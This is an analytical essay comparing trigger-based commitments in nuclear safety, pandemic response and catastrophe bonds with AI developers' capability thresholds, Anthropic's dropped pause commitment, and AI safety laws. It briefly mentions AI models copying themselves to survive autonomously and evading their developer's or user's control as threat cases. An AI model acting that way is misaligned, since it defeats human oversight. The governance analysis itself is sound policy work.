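Most of the preparation happens in the lower emergency classes, where it takes few resources. The people who would run an evacuation should already be at their posts by the time a plant declares a general emergency. Plants also use the lower classes often enough to stay in practice. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #47* counted 29 unusual events and three alerts in 2013, and nothing more serious.

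A loss of electricity can take a plant through all four classes. If the outside supply fails for 15 minutes, the plant declares an unusual event. If only one source of power remains, it declares an alert. If none remains for 15 minutes, it declares a site area emergency. If power is unlikely to return before the core is in danger, it declares a general emergency.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Development of Emergency Action Levels for Non-Passive Reactors*, guidance from the industry's trade body, calls for thresholds that plant staff can readily observe and is meant to help different plants put similar events in the same class. The plant's shift manager or emergency director makes the decision, and can declare an emergency on their own judgement when no listed condition fits.

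A threshold for action is useless if the accident destroys the instrument it depends on. After the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out most of the site's power in 2011, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered American plants to install reliable water-level gauges in the pools where they store used fuel. Each pool must have a main gauge, a backup with independent power, and a display that staff can reach after a severe accident. Industry guidance now includes three action levels that depend on these gauges.

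Nuclear plants have 15 minutes after declaring an emergency to notify state and local agencies, and they normally recommend protective measures in that time. State and local officials then decide whether to order an evacuation. PRIA's *NRC Weighs Whether Nuclear Emergency Rules Could Do More Harm* (2025), a summary of a regulatory notice, traces the deadline to an old assumption that radioactive material could escape within half an hour. The NRC is reconsidering the deadline in light of newer analyses.

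The review began with a petition about the evacuation. The petitioner estimated that, in one scenario, long displacement would kill twelve times as many members of the public as radiation would. The NRC has not endorsed that ratio, but it acknowledges studies in which prolonged displacement raised death rates among vulnerable people. A fast, well-rehearsed response can therefore still be the wrong one, and planners should find this out before an emergency.

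### The Action Matrix

Emergency action levels deal with an accident in progress. Since 2000 the NRC has used a separate system, the Reactor Oversight Process, to identify plants whose performance is declining. Plants report indicators every quarter, and the NRC checks them and adds the findings of its own inspectors. Each result gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red. One indicator counts unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, or about ten months. More than three turn it white, more than six yellow, and more than 25 red.

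The colours determine which of five columns a reactor occupies in a table called the Action Matrix, and each column has its own reply. In outline, the NRC's rules are:

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two white results in one broad area | The operator analyses the causes, and inspectors review the analysis |
| 3 | Three white results in one area, or one yellow | A wider inspection and a public meeting with the regional administrator |
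| 4 | One red result, several yellow, or repeated decline | The deepest inspection, an outside review of safety culture, and a meeting with the NRC's commissioners |
| 5 | The NRC no longer trusts the operator to protect the public | An order to shut down |

For reactors in the lower columns, the response is largely settled in advance. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process* lists Salem 2, a reactor in New Jersey, in column 2 because of a single white indicator from the second quarter of 2016, and the plant received the extra inspection that column 2 requires. Under the previous system, the NRC rated reactors about once every two years and put the worst on a Watch List. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* criticizes the list for leading to little except observation. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on it for nearly eight of that system's last ten years.

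The NRC also has careful rules for when a plant can leave a column. If an indicator returns to green before the follow-up inspection is complete, the NRC opens a substitute finding of the indicator's earlier colour, so one good quarter isn't enough to end the scrutiny. A plant in column 4 stays there until inspectors confirm that it has carried out the commitments required in a formal letter, even if all its results are green by then. NRC staff may depart from the matrix, but they must record a "deviation" when they do. Senior managers review the deviations every year and brief the commissioners.

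The NRC relies more on judgement in the most severe cases. Column 4 requires only one regulatory action, the letter, and the NRC has to consider stronger ones but need not take them. No number of red results automatically puts a plant in column 5. The NRC therefore has the most discretion where a shutdown would cost the operator most, although the worst cases also differ so much that a fixed rule might fit them badly.

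The NRC's assessment for 2025 placed 90 of the country's 95 reactors in the first column of the matrix and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. This could mean that the fleet is running very well, as the NRC believes, or that the matrix no longer distinguishes much between plants. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the commissioners voted in March 2026 for changes that, with others made or proposed since 2025, cut routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. The NRC also expects to document fewer findings of very low significance. Those hours produced few findings, but inspectors supply much of the information in the matrix, and a plant can have serious problems while its results are green, as the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did in 2002.

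### The 2009 influenza phases

A prompt, fixed response can go wrong if the trigger measures something other than the danger. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for influenza pandemics, and its upper phases depended on where a new virus was spreading, not on how many patients died. Phase 5 meant that the virus was spreading steadily through communities in at least two countries of one WHO region. Phase 6 meant that it was also spreading this way in a country in another region.

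A new H1N1 strain appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. The WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April, to phase 5 two days later and to phase 6 on 11 June, when it had reports of nearly 30,000 cases in 74 countries. That same day, its director-general, Margaret Chan, described the pandemic as moderate in severity. But several governments, including Britain's, had signed advance vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6.

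Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide from the 2009 influenza pandemic. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues estimated in 2012 that the true number was nearer 280,000, similar to an ordinary influenza season, although far more of the dead were under 65. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, vaccinated fewer than 6 million people, and cancelled 50 million doses in January 2010. Britain's vaccine contract with Baxter had a break clause, but its contract with GlaxoSmithKline did not, so Britain had no terms agreed in advance for cancelling that order.

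The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained in June 2010 of wasted public money and unjustified fear. The *BMJ* reported that some of the experts behind the WHO's earlier influenza guidance had taken payments from drug companies. Critics noticed that in May 2009 the WHO had deleted a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page about pandemics. They suspected the WHO of making a pandemic easier to declare, though the formal criteria for the pandemic phases had not included the phrase.

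In 2011, a review committee led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public-health scholar, found no evidence of wrongdoing or of commercial influence on the WHO's decisions. But it criticised the phases as needlessly complex and faulted the WHO for having no consistent measure of severity and for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret. The committee's broadest conclusion was that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic, so it did not think governments had simply done too much.

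The WHO left severity out because the first death rates in an outbreak are often far too high, since nobody yet knows how many mild cases have gone uncounted. Vaccine also takes about six months to produce, so a government that waits for a reliable death rate may receive its doses after the main wave. The criticism of the contracts is stronger, because a government could have reserved factory capacity at phase 6 and decided how much to order once it knew how dangerous the virus was.

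In 2013 the WHO replaced the six phases with four, which would describe the global spread of the virus. Each government would instead assess its own risk and choose its own measures. This removed both the automatic purchase and the automatic response. The WHO declared an international emergency over Covid-19 on 30 January 2020, but many governments waited to see what would happen. The independent panel that later reviewed the pandemic called February 2020 a lost month.

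### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

During the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, large sums of aid arrived months after they would have done the most good. The World Bank estimated that an automatic fund could have released $100 million in July, about three months before money on that scale began to flow. The bank created such a fund, the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, and in mid-2017 raised $425 million of cover for the world's poorest countries.

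Bonds made up $320 million of this, and similar contracts called swaps made up the rest. Investors in the riskier bonds earned more than 11 per cent a year, and in return they would lose their money if an outbreak met published conditions. For Ebola, the conditions included at least 250 deaths in total and at least 20 in a second country. The payout would start at $45 million and rise to $150 million at 2,500 deaths.

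The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak on 1 August 2018. It killed 2,287 people before it ended in June 2020, but the bonds paid nothing because only a handful of those deaths were in Uganda, the one other country the outbreak reached. Congo did receive tens of millions of dollars from a smaller cash fund in the same facility, because officials could release that money at their discretion.

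Covid-19 eventually met the conditions. A coronavirus outbreak had to have lasted twelve weeks and caused 250 deaths, 20 of them in a second country, and a statistical test had to show that cases in the poorer countries were still growing.

| Condition | When Covid-19 met it |
|---|---|
| 250 deaths | About 1 February 2020 |
| 20 deaths in a second country | Late February, in Iran |
| Twelve weeks since the start | Late March |
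| Growth in poorer countries | Confirmed in mid-April |

On 27 April the facility divided $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64 countries, or about $3 million each. By then the world had recorded more than 200,000 deaths. The World Bank Group had approved a $14 billion package of ordinary finance in March, before the insurance paid anything.

Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the design of the bank's pandemic bonds was bound to fail, because money to contain an outbreak does the most good before hundreds of people have died. The bank could answer that investors will only accept conditions that nobody can manipulate, and that looser conditions would have made the cover more expensive. But in 2020 it dropped its plans for a second issue.

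### Basis risk

Basis risk is the insurance term for the gap between what a trigger measures and the harm it is meant to indicate. An ordinary policy pays after someone assesses the loss, which is slow. A policy that pays when a river gauge reads 5 metres can pay the next day, but it will also pay if the embankment holds, and it will not pay a family flooded by a burst drain when the river is at 3 metres.

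The two pandemic schemes erred in opposite directions:

| | Severe harm | Mild harm |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger met | Intended response | Vaccine contracts, 2009 |
| Trigger not met, or met late | Pandemic bonds, 2018–2020 | Intended inaction |

The phases had too few conditions for the spending that depended on them, while the bonds had too many conditions for a payout. Each added condition reduces mistaken payouts but increases missed ones. If a serious outbreak has a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of four independent conditions in time, it has only a 66 per cent chance (0.9^4) of meeting all four. In practice, conditions tend to be met together, so the loss is usually smaller. But the payout still has to wait for the last condition, which for Covid-19 added about seven weeks after the deaths in Iran.

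The bonds also counted only confirmed and reported deaths. A country with few laboratories confirms few deaths, so the places that most needed the money were the least able to show that they qualified.

Some basis risk is unavoidable, because a trigger that matched the harm perfectly could not activate until the harm had occurred. Designers can choose whether a trigger errs toward false alarms or missed threats, and the choice should depend on how much harm a mistaken response would do and how easily people could reverse it. Mistakenly paying $3 million to a poor country's health service is a smaller loss than mistakenly ordering 94 million doses, and a mistaken evacuation can kill people. Nuclear plants reduce the problem by dividing the response into four stages and letting the emergency director act without a listed trigger. The discretionary cash fund provided similar flexibility for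 Congo.

### Karnofsky's tripwires

An AI developer faces acute basis risk because it can test a model's abilities but not the catastrophe they might cause. The fullest early account of how to plan for this is Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He had helped METR develop the idea in 2023. Companies had already published their first policies, but without explaining how they had chosen their thresholds.

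Karnofsky works through one example, an AI model that could take the place of an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them want to use it to kill. If anyone could consult such an adviser, many more people would be capable of an attack. A model has his "tripwire capability", usually called a capability threshold, if it can give a malicious person with a college education but no relevant experience a substantial chance of success. He suggests that "substantial" could mean more than 10 per cent.

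If a model has this ability, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from obtaining the advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice it would have to pause development when the warning signs appeared.

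Those signs come from tests that are easier and cheaper than the real task. Laboratory trials on a safe substitute, like his limit evals, are the most informative. Researchers could also ask a human expert to play the part of the model in a chat with novices, see where the novices need help, and turn those exchanges into automatic tests. Written questions on biology and chemistry are the cheapest option. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a useful adviser. If it does well, it may still lack the dangerous ability, but the questions no longer give the developer a reason to think so.

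Karnofsky also recommends a safety margin below the threshold, which deliberately accepts basis risk in one direction. Some developers will pay for strong security before they need it, but a dangerous model is less likely to arrive before that security is in place.

The scheme suits only some dangers. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, Karnofsky points out in his follow-up paper, a developer should adopt it as soon as the risk is at all plausible, and has no need of a threshold. He also leaves out harms that society could contain after the first incidents, as banks might do with a wave of AI-assisted fraud. He looked for threats with a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion in damage, or a smaller but real likelihood of more than $100 billion. Besides advice to novices, he proposed five candidates:

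- helping a moderately resourced state to develop far more destructive chemical or biological weapons
- raising such a state's hacking abilities to the level of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of serious software flaws
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for the same effect
- automating AI research, or greatly accelerating it

He acknowledges that the evidence is uneven. Pandemics have caused trillions of dollars in losses, which makes the weapons cases fairly easy to defend. He thinks the case for the two hacking thresholds is weaker, and he doesn't try to estimate the dollar cost of a manipulated election.

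The scheme is strongest at planning actions and resources. A company that expects to cross a threshold in two years can work out how many security engineers to hire now. Painter (2025), METR's policy director, reports in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* that company executives who had thought of security as good publicity realised that inadequate security could one day delay their next model, and hired accordingly. One person also told him that a company of only 30 people might have to stop its research and put everyone to work on security.

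Some companies did not decide in advance which action they would take. Google DeepMind's first framework listed dangerous capabilities and a range of safeguards but did not specify which safeguards went with which capability. The company planned to decide case by case, which gives up much of the benefit of planning ahead.

Rules for standing down are less developed. Karnofsky allows an escape clause, similar to the competitor clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks, but a company that used it would be relaxing its safeguards because the world had become more dangerous. In the version Painter describes, the company would also have to press for government action, though he said in 2025 that what would count as doing so still needed to be worked out. Companies also need a rule for the more ordinary case in which the danger from a given model falls, for instance because suppliers of synthetic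 DNA screen their customers more strictly.

Painter foresaw another problem with the tests. Developers had mostly argued that their models were safe because the models failed certain tasks, but models were failing fewer and fewer tasks. METR had spent months designing research problems that took human experts eight hours, and AI models already did about as well on them as the experts did in their first two hours. He suggested that future triggers might have to rely on records of how people use a model or on incident reports, which measure something closer to the harm but become available later than test results.

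### What experts want companies to do

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists what should happen when an AI system exceeds a threshold. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford. In autumn 2024, they invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), but only about 116 reached the questions on how companies should respond.

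In their summary, Schuett and colleagues report that most experts wanted companies to disclose a breach publicly and inform the main parties concerned, but did not agree on what else companies should do. The separate answers show rather more agreement than that, at least about capability thresholds:

| What a company should do | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 1.23 |
| Tell its board | 1.20 |
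| Tell an independent public body | 1.16 |
| Tell the government | 1.04 |
| Pause if it cannot provide adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Announce the breach publicly (any type of threshold) | 0.81 |

Adding safeguards was more popular than public disclosure, and a pause was about as popular. But "add safeguards" is too vague an intention for an outsider to check promptly. Respondents largely agreed (1.13) that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability. They were evenly balanced (0.00) on whether a company should be forbidden to release a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because risk estimates are so unreliable.

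Support for a pause varied with the wording of the condition. The plain statement that capability thresholds should help decide whether to pause development averaged only 0.50 and divided respondents more than almost any other statement in the survey. Support rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company lacked adequate safeguards, and to 1.27 for "red lines", meaning capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards.

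The survey may overstate support for thresholds in general, since it did not include a question on whether they were a good idea. Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, giving the idea an average score of 0.5, compared with 1.33 from everyone else.

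## What makes a commitment hold

A company gives up very little when it promises a pause in advance. Keeping the promise gets harder once the model is ready, customers are waiting and a rival is a few weeks behind. By then the people who made the promise may have good reasons to break it.

### Why good plans get abandoned

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan beforehand but not the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. A government can abandon such a plan without being weak or dishonest. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated this with a flood plain. A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere and the policy costs nothing. But once there are houses on the plain, the government's best choice is to protect them. Builders can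 work this out, so they build anyway, and the government ends up paying for the defences.

The economist Thomas Schelling had studied the same problem in bargaining and nuclear deterrence. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) he described a kidnapper who would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet but cannot make the promise believable. Schelling suggested that the victim could confess to a crime of his own, which the kidnapper could reveal if the victim broke his promise. He also noted that a company benefits from its legal "right" to be sued, because few people would lend to a company they could not take to court.

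The social theorist Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to explain how people bind themselves. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering his ship on to their rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast, plug their ears with wax and ignore him if he begged for release. The wax was as necessary as the rope, because a crew that could hear the song or Ulysses's arguments might have untied him. Elster later became more doubtful about applying the story to politics, where people who write binding rules are often trying to bind somebody else.

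A hypothetical AI company shows how binding a commitment has to be. The company is considering a promise to pause for six months if a model passes a test of dangerous skill, and it puts the chance of that at one in four. If people believed the promise, it would be worth $1 billion in recruits, customers and goodwill from regulators. The pause would cost $3 billion in lost business. Releasing the model without safeguards would carry a 2 per cent chance of a $500 billion catastrophe, an expected loss to the world of $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $0.4 billion.

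- Value of making the promise and keeping it: 1 − 0.25 × (3 − 0.4) = $0.35 billion
- Gain from breaking it after a model passes the test: 3 − 0.4 = $2.6 billion

Before a model passes the test, the company does better with a promise it will keep than with no promise. Once a model passes, the company already has its $1 billion and can gain another $2.6 billion by breaking the promise. Customers and regulators who can work this out won't believe the promise, so the company never gets the $1 billion. It would be better off if it could bind itself to keep the promise.

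A penalty can do this if it is large enough. If G is the gain from breaking the promise and d is the probability that somebody detects the breach and imposes the penalty, then:

penalty > G / d

The penalty must exceed $2.6 billion if it is certain to be imposed, and $5.2 billion if the chance is one in two. If the chance is one in ten, it must exceed $26 billion, which is more than the company is worth, so no fine would be enough.

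### Devices that bind

Law binds a company by giving a court or regulator the power to penalize it. Laws are slow to write and correct, and legislators usually know less about the technology than the companies do. Private contracts are quicker to write but can be just as rigid, as Britain found in 2009 when one of its vaccine contracts had no break clause.

Outside verification raises d, the chance of detection, so a smaller penalty is enough to make a promise hold. The inspectors must have access to secret material, which companies dislike sharing, and the expertise to understand it. They must also not depend on the company for their income. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets similar conditions for reviewers of the company's risk assessments and acknowledges that no well-established organisations do this work.

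Nobody has to set up a reputational penalty, but it is weakest when the company thinks the most is at stake. If breaking the promise would cost the invented company $0.4 billion a year in lost trust for ten years, the $4 billion total is enough to deter it. But if the company expects the next few models to settle who leads the industry, it may count only the first five years, which total $2 billion, and that is not enough.

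A company can also put money at risk by depositing it with a third party that keeps it, or gives it away, if the company breaks the promise. The deposit can be exactly the size the formula requires. At an interest rate of 8 per cent, though, a deposit of $2.6 billion costs $208 million a year, which a large company could afford but a small competitor could not.

Automatic execution, as in the World Bank's pandemic bonds, removes the decision about whether to respond. For an AI company, an outside body might hold a key needed to release any model that scores above a certain level on a test. Executives then couldn't give in to pressure, but they also couldn't correct a faulty trigger.

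All these devices also hold a company to a rule that turns out to be wrong. In the example, a pause before releasing a dangerous model avoids an expected loss of $10 billion at a cost of $3 billion, a net benefit of $7 billion. A pause before releasing a harmless model wastes $3 billion. If r is the share of pauses that are mistaken, a binding rule is better than a company that never pauses when:

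7 × (1 − r) > 3 × r, or r < 0.7

The rule can therefore be wrong in two cases out of three and still be worth having. The case for it is weaker if the company would sometimes have used its freedom well.

An escape clause reduces the harm a rigid promise can do by stating in advance when the promise no longer applies. But somebody has to judge whether the condition has been met. If the company that made the promise decides this, the promise may be hardly stronger than a statement of intent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles departures from its Action Matrix better, because staff have to record each one and senior managers review them.

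### Anthropic's pause commitment

In AI, the best-known promise to pause is Anthropic's. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces its history. In September 2023 the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which matched levels of capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

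The promise had an escape clause from the start. The first version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, applied whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In both versions, Anthropic would decide whether the condition had been met.

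Anthropic lists other changes in the policy's changelog, several of which loosened the rules. In October 2024 the company stopped specifying its tests in advance and dropped a fixed safety buffer. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would prompt more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders, and it put that standard into force the same month.

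The company gave sensible reasons for each change. For example, its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve them in advance, and the ASL-3 standard was mainly meant to prevent large numbers of people from using an unguarded model. But in each case, the company that had to obey the rule also decided how to rewrite it.

The commitment influenced what Anthropic did in 2025. The company was unsure whether its new model had crossed the threshold for help with biological weapons, but it activated ASL-3 safeguards anyway. These included classifiers, which are programs that check users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, believed that the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy.

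On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 removed the pause commitment. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do, but security strong enough to stop theft by a state is now only a recommendation for the whole industry. The company also began publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and a safety roadmap of what it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In April 2026, version 3.1 added that Anthropic might still pause in circumstances its remaining commitments don't cover, and the current text says it would "strongly consider" doing so.

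### The case for dropping it

When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) argued that it could not meet the hardest requirements alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

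A pause by one company might also make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Karnofsky thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He also argued that a company is more persuasive in calling for a general slowdown while it is among the leaders than after it has stopped competing.

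Karnofsky's other main argument is that a commitment to pause can discourage honesty about risk. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds requiring safeguards the company could not build in time. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would then have meant a pause, perhaps for years, so everyone involved had a reason to find that it was still below it. In the invented example, the penalty applies to a company that releases a model after it passes the test. Raising the penalty would discourage an open breach but give the company more reason to prefer a lenient test. A company may be more willing to say that the risk is high if saying so doesn't require it to stop.

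The thresholds had also proved unclear. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Karnofsky concluded that a company will probably start to believe its models are dangerous well before it can convince anybody else, and that this is a bad time to be committed to stopping.

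### The case against

Critics reply that people relied on the promise. Some said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them the policy bound the company, and others said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected the policy to change a lot and that a voluntary pause had never been a main aim, though he wished the original had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Williams and Freund find that many people understood the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

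A pause would also have been a signal that is hard to fake. If a company gives up billions of dollars because it thinks its model is dangerous, a regulator can't easily dismiss that as publicity. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report would get the same reaction if it described the risk as unacceptably high and then justified releasing the model anyway. Karnofsky expected a pause in the current political climate to make Anthropic look deluded. The disagreement is about how politicians would react, and neither side has much evidence because nobody has tried a pause.

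Other companies may copy the retreat. Eleven have adopted frameworks since Anthropic published the first, and many modelled theirs on it. They could drop their own promises to pause without adding the Risk Reports and roadmap that Anthropic introduced as compensation. Some critics also rejected the distinction between careful and careless developers on which Anthropic's argument depends. They argued that a company's behavior is what makes it careful, so a company that keeps pace with careless developers is no longer careful.

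The proposal for retroactive if-then commitments, which would hold companies to conditions they might have accepted in 2020, takes the opposite approach to ambiguity from Anthropic's. It would count nearly meeting a condition as meeting it, on the grounds that a developer should stop when a model looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. Development would resume once safety researchers agreed on the necessary safeguards and companies put them in place. But the proposal has no force as a commitment, because nobody made the promise and nobody would face consequences for breaking it. Anyone writing the conditions today also knows which ones AI has already met.

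Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but later viewed it more favourably. They think it was better for Anthropic to drop its promise openly and explain why than to keep it and fall behind, or to keep it on paper and use the escape clause, which would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They had never thought a real pause was likely, so they thought less was lost than other critics did. But they call for more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum number of staff for the safety goals, and object that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. They also argue that if the problem is collective action, the company should push harder for regulation. They leave open whether the change will do good overall, since that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how its competitors react.

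This history is what the theory of time inconsistency would have led us to expect. The promise held in 2025, when Anthropic could keep it without much sacrifice, and the company withdrew it before keeping it might have lost the company its position. That doesn't show bad faith, because a company will rewrite a rule at about the same time whether it finds the rule mistaken or too hard to keep, and an outsider can't easily tell which happened. The original policy would have been more credible if somebody outside the company had needed to agree to the change. Under the current policy, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic.

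### Promises that depend on competitors

A conditional commitment binds a company only if its competitors behave in a certain way. Anthropic put three of these in an appendix to its policy:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
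| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The promises to delay apply only to models that can automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. They also don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no specific duty to delay.

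OpenAI's framework commits the company to keeping its safeguards unless another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then reduce its own under the conditions described earlier. Anthropic's old escape clause worked the same way. Williams and Freund point out that under the new version, Anthropic instead starts with weaker future safeguards and strengthens them if its competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

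Whether companies start with strong or weak safeguards can decide where they end up. If two companies each keep strong safeguards until the other weakens theirs, both can keep them indefinitely. If each waits for the other to strengthen its safeguards first, both can stay at the lower level indefinitely, even though each would prefer that both were safer. The starting point also matters when a company can't tell what its competitor is doing. Under OpenAI's rule, the company keeps its safeguards, whereas under Anthropic's it need not add any. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

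Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and does not expect it to solve the coordination problem. He didn't want Anthropic to promise a pause whenever it lacked proof of its competitors' good behaviour, because such a promise could force it into a very damaging pause that nobody thought was useful. If he is right that some competitors would welcome the chance to overtake Anthropic, conditional promises can't persuade them to slow down, because such promises work only between companies that would all rather slow down together.

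### What the law adds

A law applies to companies that would never have made the promise. Anthropic credits voluntary frameworks with helping to shape three sets of rules, in California, New York and the European Union. All three require large developers to have a written framework, but they differ in what they require when a model reaches a threshold:

| Rules | Severe harm | Duty at a threshold | Maximum fine |
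|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Follow the company's own published framework | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely the same as California's | Largely the same as California's | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Significant effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, with no figure | Proceed only if the company has determined that the risks are acceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

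California's SB 53 counts a harm only if the model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The developer's framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for such risks and what safeguards it applies. The law doesn't set these thresholds or require a pause. It penalises a developer that breaks a commitment to pause in its own framework, but the developer can withdraw the commitment by amending the framework, provided that it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

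This gives companies a reason to make only modest promises in the document that the law enforces. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" more narrowly than California law does, to mean threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. An AI-assisted attack that killed 60 people would meet California's definition but fall far short of Anthropic's.

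New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of harm to at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

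The European code comes closest to an obligation to stop. A company that signs it must define levels of risk in advance and add a safety margin. It may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market. But the company writes the criteria and applies them, so a lenient company can find its own risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, although the AI Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

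The fines look small beside the $2.6 billion that the invented company would gain by breaking its promise. California's maximum for one violation is less than a two-thousandth of that amount. If the company had a turnover of $50 billion, Europe's maximum would be $1.5 billion, which is too little to deter it even if the fine were certain. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model, which is a stronger power because it takes away the gain itself. Nobody then has to estimate the gain to set the right penalty.

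### Proposals for shared rules

In the autumn of 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for limits that would apply to everyone. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry to control the pace together, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for its competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

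At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

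A shared rule reduces how much a company loses by keeping its promise to pause, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to break that promise. Suppose $2.5 billion of the invented company's $3 billion loss is business that goes to its rivals during the pause. If every company pauses, each loses only $0.5 billion. But a company that secretly continues avoids that loss and can take business from all the others, so the penalty has to be at least as large as before. Embedded evaluators would make a secret breach harder, but an accord without penalties relies on reputation to deter breaches.

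OpenAI's proposal concerns the indicator. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "common limits" that developers would agree not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower values meaning better prediction (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Pachocki expects new and transformative abilities to appear when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. A general measure like this might warn of a danger that nobody has yet written a test for.

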